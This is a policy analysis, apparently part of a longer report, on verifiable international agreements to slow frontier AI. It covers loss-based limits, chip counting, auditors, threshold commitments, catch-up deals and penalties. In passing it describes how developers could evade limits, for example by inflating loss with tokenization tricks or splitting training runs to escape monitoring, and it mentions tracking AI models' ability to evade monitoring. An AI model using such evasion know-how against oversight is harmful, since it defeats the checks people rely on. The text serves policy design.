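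Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures in reply, but listed three problems with using them as a limit. One is that loss does not capture what a model learns later through reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

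Companies could also raise their models' loss on purpose while giving up almost no capability. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it gives zero probability to any text containing a Z. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might find it much harder to tell whether an unusual way of dividing text into tokens was a trick or honest research.

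Finally, a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to focus more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some of the recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that further training alone could turn today's pretrained models into an AI that outperforms human AI researchers. If so, the limit would not slow the development that worries people most.

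Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds how a company divides its compute among different kinds of work. This last measure is probably the easiest to audit because data centers keep records of the jobs they run, though a company could label research as something else. Using several measures makes cheating harder, but only if the agreement states in advance what happens when they conflict, because otherwise each company will cite the one that suits it.

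### How to verify

The earlier plan for monitored data centers and limits on training draws on a draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in which the United States and China would lead a coalition. Scher and colleagues make verification central because the two countries do not trust each other. The available methods differ in what they can detect and which secrets they put at risk.

| Method | What it can check | Feasibility in late 2026 | What it exposes |
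|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and visiting data centers | How much training a country could do | Good for large civilian sites, poor for military sites and smuggled chips | Where a country's computing power is |
| Monitoring what the chips run | Whether a job is within the rules | Immature | Training methods, possibly customers' data |
| Embedded auditors | Progress, safety practices, AI's role in research | In use at Anthropic and OpenAI | Nearly everything the company does not withhold |
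| Staff reports and interviews | Secret projects, broken promises | Good where the law protects staff | Researchers' unpublished ideas |

Counting chips is practical, except at military sites, as long as most chips are in large data centers. A government with nothing to hide may still refuse to admit foreign inspectors, and its rival cannot tell why. Developers might also learn to spread one training run over many clusters, each too small to monitor. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the data traffic that a distributed run would create, though a skilled evader might disguise that traffic.

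Ideally, monitoring chips would distinguish training from the ordinary use of a finished model and reveal nothing else. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because the model generates huge numbers of answers while it learns, and much of that work looks like ordinary use. A limit that covered only pretraining would therefore push companies toward the training that is hardest for inspectors to recognize.

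Auditors can see much more, but may still not reach a clear answer. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. An agreement that depends on knowing a company's exact speed would lead to repeated disputes. To check for tricks with loss, auditors would also have to read the company's training algorithms and data, which rivals would most like to steal. Theft of models or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in the role-playing games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied, so the auditors themselves would need strong security.

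Staff are a cheaper source of information, and a company cannot easily hide a large project from the people working on it. This may matter because, in the same games, technology firms stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Barnett proposes regular interviews with researchers, and notes that so few people can advance the frontier that others might notice if a government recruited them for a secret program. But in an authoritarian country, a researcher who spoke to foreign inspectors could go to prison. Interviews will also reveal less as AI takes over more of the research, which is when a speed limit would matter most.

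Since every method has gaps, negotiators should combine them. If three independent methods each have a 30 percent chance of catching a violation in a given period, there is a 66 percent chance that at least one will catch it. But if each also has a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14 percent. The parties should therefore investigate an alarm before retaliating.

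### Whom to require

A developer may be willing to hold back if its rivals do too, but afraid to go first. A threshold commitment removes that fear, because each developer's promise takes effect only once enough others have made the same promise.

Suppose there are five equal developers. Restraint costs each participant 4, and each participant's restraint is worth 1.5 to every developer, including itself.

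| Participants | Each participant gets | Each outsider gets | All five together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| 5 | 3.5 | – | 17.5 |

With a threshold of three, signing is safe, because if only two sign, neither has to do anything and neither loses 1. If three sign, each gains 0.5, and none will openly withdraw, because that would end the agreement and the gain. But all five would rather be outsiders, who get 4.5 without doing anything, so each may wait for three others to sign. Once three have signed, a fourth has no reason to join, because its payoff would fall from 4.5 to 2.

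A threshold of five prevents this free riding but lets any one developer block the agreement. Suppose each developer has a 10 percent chance of refusing for reasons of its own. The chance that enough are willing is 59 percent with a threshold of five, 92 percent with four and 99 percent with three. If exactly the required number take part, the average total benefit is 10.3 with a threshold of five, 12.9 with four and 10.4 with three, so four is the best choice. If each developer has a 30 percent chance of refusing, three is better.

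A treaty that can't take effect without certain countries may stall or give those countries bargaining power. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has still not taken effect after thirty years because all 44 countries it names must ratify it first. The Kyoto Protocol required ratification by countries that produced at least 55 percent of the industrial world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. When the United States refused to join, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which won European support for its entry to the World Trade Organization before it ratified. Like Kyoto's, an AI agreement's threshold should be based on shares, in this case of frontier computing power, instead of the number of companies, so that three minor developers could not bring the agreement into effect.

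A threshold removes the fear of acting alone but not the temptation to cheat. If one of three participants secretly races, it gets 3 instead of 0.5 and the other two each lose 1, so the other methods of enforcement are still necessary.

To bring in the two outsiders, someone has to impose a penalty of more than 2.5 on each for staying out. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions penalized outsiders that wanted to keep trading in the chemicals it controlled. Governments could deny outsiders public contracts or advanced chips, but companies that tried something similar would risk an antitrust suit. Lifland and colleagues suggest that starting with domestic rules and then extending them internationally may be better. A law that applied to every American developer at once would need no threshold at home, and Congress could make a stricter second stage conditional on China joining.

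### What to offer a country that is behind

A country that is behind has reason to refuse a limit, because accepting it may mean giving up its chance to catch up. Stafford and Trager ask whether the leader could offer it something in return. The model in their preliminary draft has two states. In each period, each state decides whether to fund research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. After some unknown number of discoveries, one state reaches transformative AI. From then on, that state receives a prize in every period and the other suffers a loss.

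Under the proposed deal, the state that is behind stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower one of its older ones, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader withholds a discovery or the follower resumes research, both race from then on. The follower gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research, the leader is certain to finish first, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

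The leader could not just pay the follower to stop racing. If it paid in installments, the follower would fall further behind until it could no longer threaten to race, and the leader would stop paying. If it paid everything at the start, the follower could take the money and race anyway. Sharing knowledge keeps the follower close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep honoring the deal. For the same reason, renting the follower access to the leader's AI models is a weak offer, because the leader could cut off access once the follower had stopped developing its own models.

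Whether the deal is self-enforcing depends on the size of the gap between leader and follower. If AI brings only small everyday benefits, a follower that is far enough behind gives up even without a deal. If the benefits are larger, it would rather race no matter how far behind it is. A deal may then be possible only when the gap is middling, because a follower close behind prefers its own chance of winning, and a leader far ahead has little to fear and keeps its discoveries. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the deal works only when the gap is two discoveries, since one is too small and three is too large. Larger stakes can make a deal easier, because the leader then worries about a follower that is further behind. But if the everyday benefits are too high, the deal doesn't work at any gap.

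Monitoring does not have to be perfect. A follower may be more willing to join if it can cheat a little, and cheating on a large scale would probably require new staff and equipment that others would notice. A leader could not easily profit from a hidden discovery without revealing it.

The model's main precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons agree not to seek them and receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that military alliances also contributed, and that some critics think civilian assistance helped spread weapons technology. AI makes this problem worse because a method that improves a model for medical research may also improve one that writes cyberattacks. The leader would therefore struggle to find discoveries that are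 valuable to the follower but harmless.

The deal has a further weakness when applied to the United States and China. China would have to accept that the United States will reach transformative AI first, and the model ends at that point, so it includes no way to enforce a promise about how the winner will behave afterwards. The facilitators of the role-playing games came to believe that good outcomes often depend on an agreement that protects each state's autonomy. An American promise to respect China's autonomy would be more credible if China kept some means of retaliating, such as its nuclear weapons.

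American policy has been moving away from this kind of bargain. Stan reported that Amodei's September essay asked Washington to withhold chips and called for a crackdown on Chinese access to data centers abroad. In Stafford and Trager's model, if the gap is now too small, such measures could help by making China less confident of winning. If they widen the gap too far, the United States will see no need to offer anything. Nobody knows how to convert a lead of four to six months into the model's units, so the model can't be used to tell which outcome is more likely.

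### How to change the terms

An agreement about AI will need frequent revision, but a fixed end date encourages members to race before it arrives, for the reasons given in the earlier discussion of repeated games. Negotiators can instead set dates for review and keep the current limit in force until members agree on a new one.

Most limits also build up pressure while they are in force, which Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. If companies may not train stronger models but keep looking for better methods, they accumulate unused discoveries. Suppose a limit freezes capabilities for a year while research continues at its normal pace. A company that breaks the agreement after three months can jump about three months ahead, while one that waits until the end of the year can jump a full year. The temptation to defect therefore grows every month, so the agreement's own design undermines it.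 Someone could also steal the unused discoveries.

Lifting the limit gradually reduces the shock when it ends. If, after that year, the limit rises by two months' worth of normal progress each month, companies will take another year to use up their backlog. A gradual lift does not reduce the temptation during the freeze, however. Larsen and colleagues would also restrict research into better pretraining methods, which would reduce the backlog but is harder to verify than a limit on training runs. A slower pace from the start may be easier to sustain than a complete freeze, because a smaller backlog builds up.

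Starting with a short wait and tightening gradually also lets auditors learn what a violation looks like before much depends on catching one. Anthropic calls its 14-day wait before using new models in capabilities research an experiment, and Amodei hopes to formalize such voluntary steps over time. The agreement should state in advance the conditions for moving to the next stage, for example that auditors have checked every member twice. Without such conditions, a company can describe its first step as temporary for as long as it likes.

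Penalties have to be large enough to deter cheating without ending the agreement over a small breach. If a violation gains a company 2 units per period for two periods, it is worth 4. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty must be at least 8, because below that a company gains on average by cheating. A penalty can be kept in proportion by cancelling the advantage the company gained. A company that started a training run six weeks early could be required to delay its next one by 12 weeks, while its rivals could move theirs forward by six. For a minor or doubtful breach, extra inspections may be enough.

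Members also need a lawful way to leave, or the cautious ones will not join. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country withdraw with three months' notice if it explains which extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. An AI agreement could require inspectors to stay throughout the notice period, which should be long enough for the other members to restart their own programs. It could also let members suspend the limit if an outsider was about to overtake them. An independent body should confirm the danger, because a company judging alone can always find a rival that looks threatening.

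### Whether lasting rules would protect bad rules or present winners

The features that make an agreement last can also make it hard to correct. If governments had agreed in 2023 to restrict only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the rule would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026. Companies that benefited from the gap would then have had a reason to oppose closing it.

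Karpf objected to letting the company that is winning the race decide its pace, and the choice of limit does affect who wins. Suppose a follower is six months behind. If everyone must stop at the leader's current level, the follower catches up in six months, so the leader may refuse. If everyone must go at half speed, the order stays the same and the follower needs a year to reach the leader's current level, so the follower may refuse. A compromise would apply the half-speed rule only to developers that have reached that level. The follower would get there after six months, during which the leader would make three months' worth of normal progress. The agreement would therefore halve the lead.

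Others want people outside the race to help set the rules. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and national governments. Such an assembly might well prefer a slower pace. In an AP-NORC poll cited by josefely (2026) in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. An article on *the limits of a coalition of democracies* would give the power to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems to a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any one coalition. It would also give the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central role in setting standards.

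Neither body would control any chips, so Washington and Beijing could ignore its decisions. A more modest arrangement would let outsiders force a review and require members to publish their reasons for rejecting a change.

Negotiators can also make some parts of an agreement easier to change than others. The duty to keep some limit on self-improving AI could last indefinitely, while the definition of that limit came up for review every six months. If auditors found that companies were exploiting the definition, a technical panel could tighten it immediately, and members could reverse the decision by a two-thirds vote. A company that profited from a loophole would then have to persuade its rivals to reopen it, rather than just block a vote to close it.
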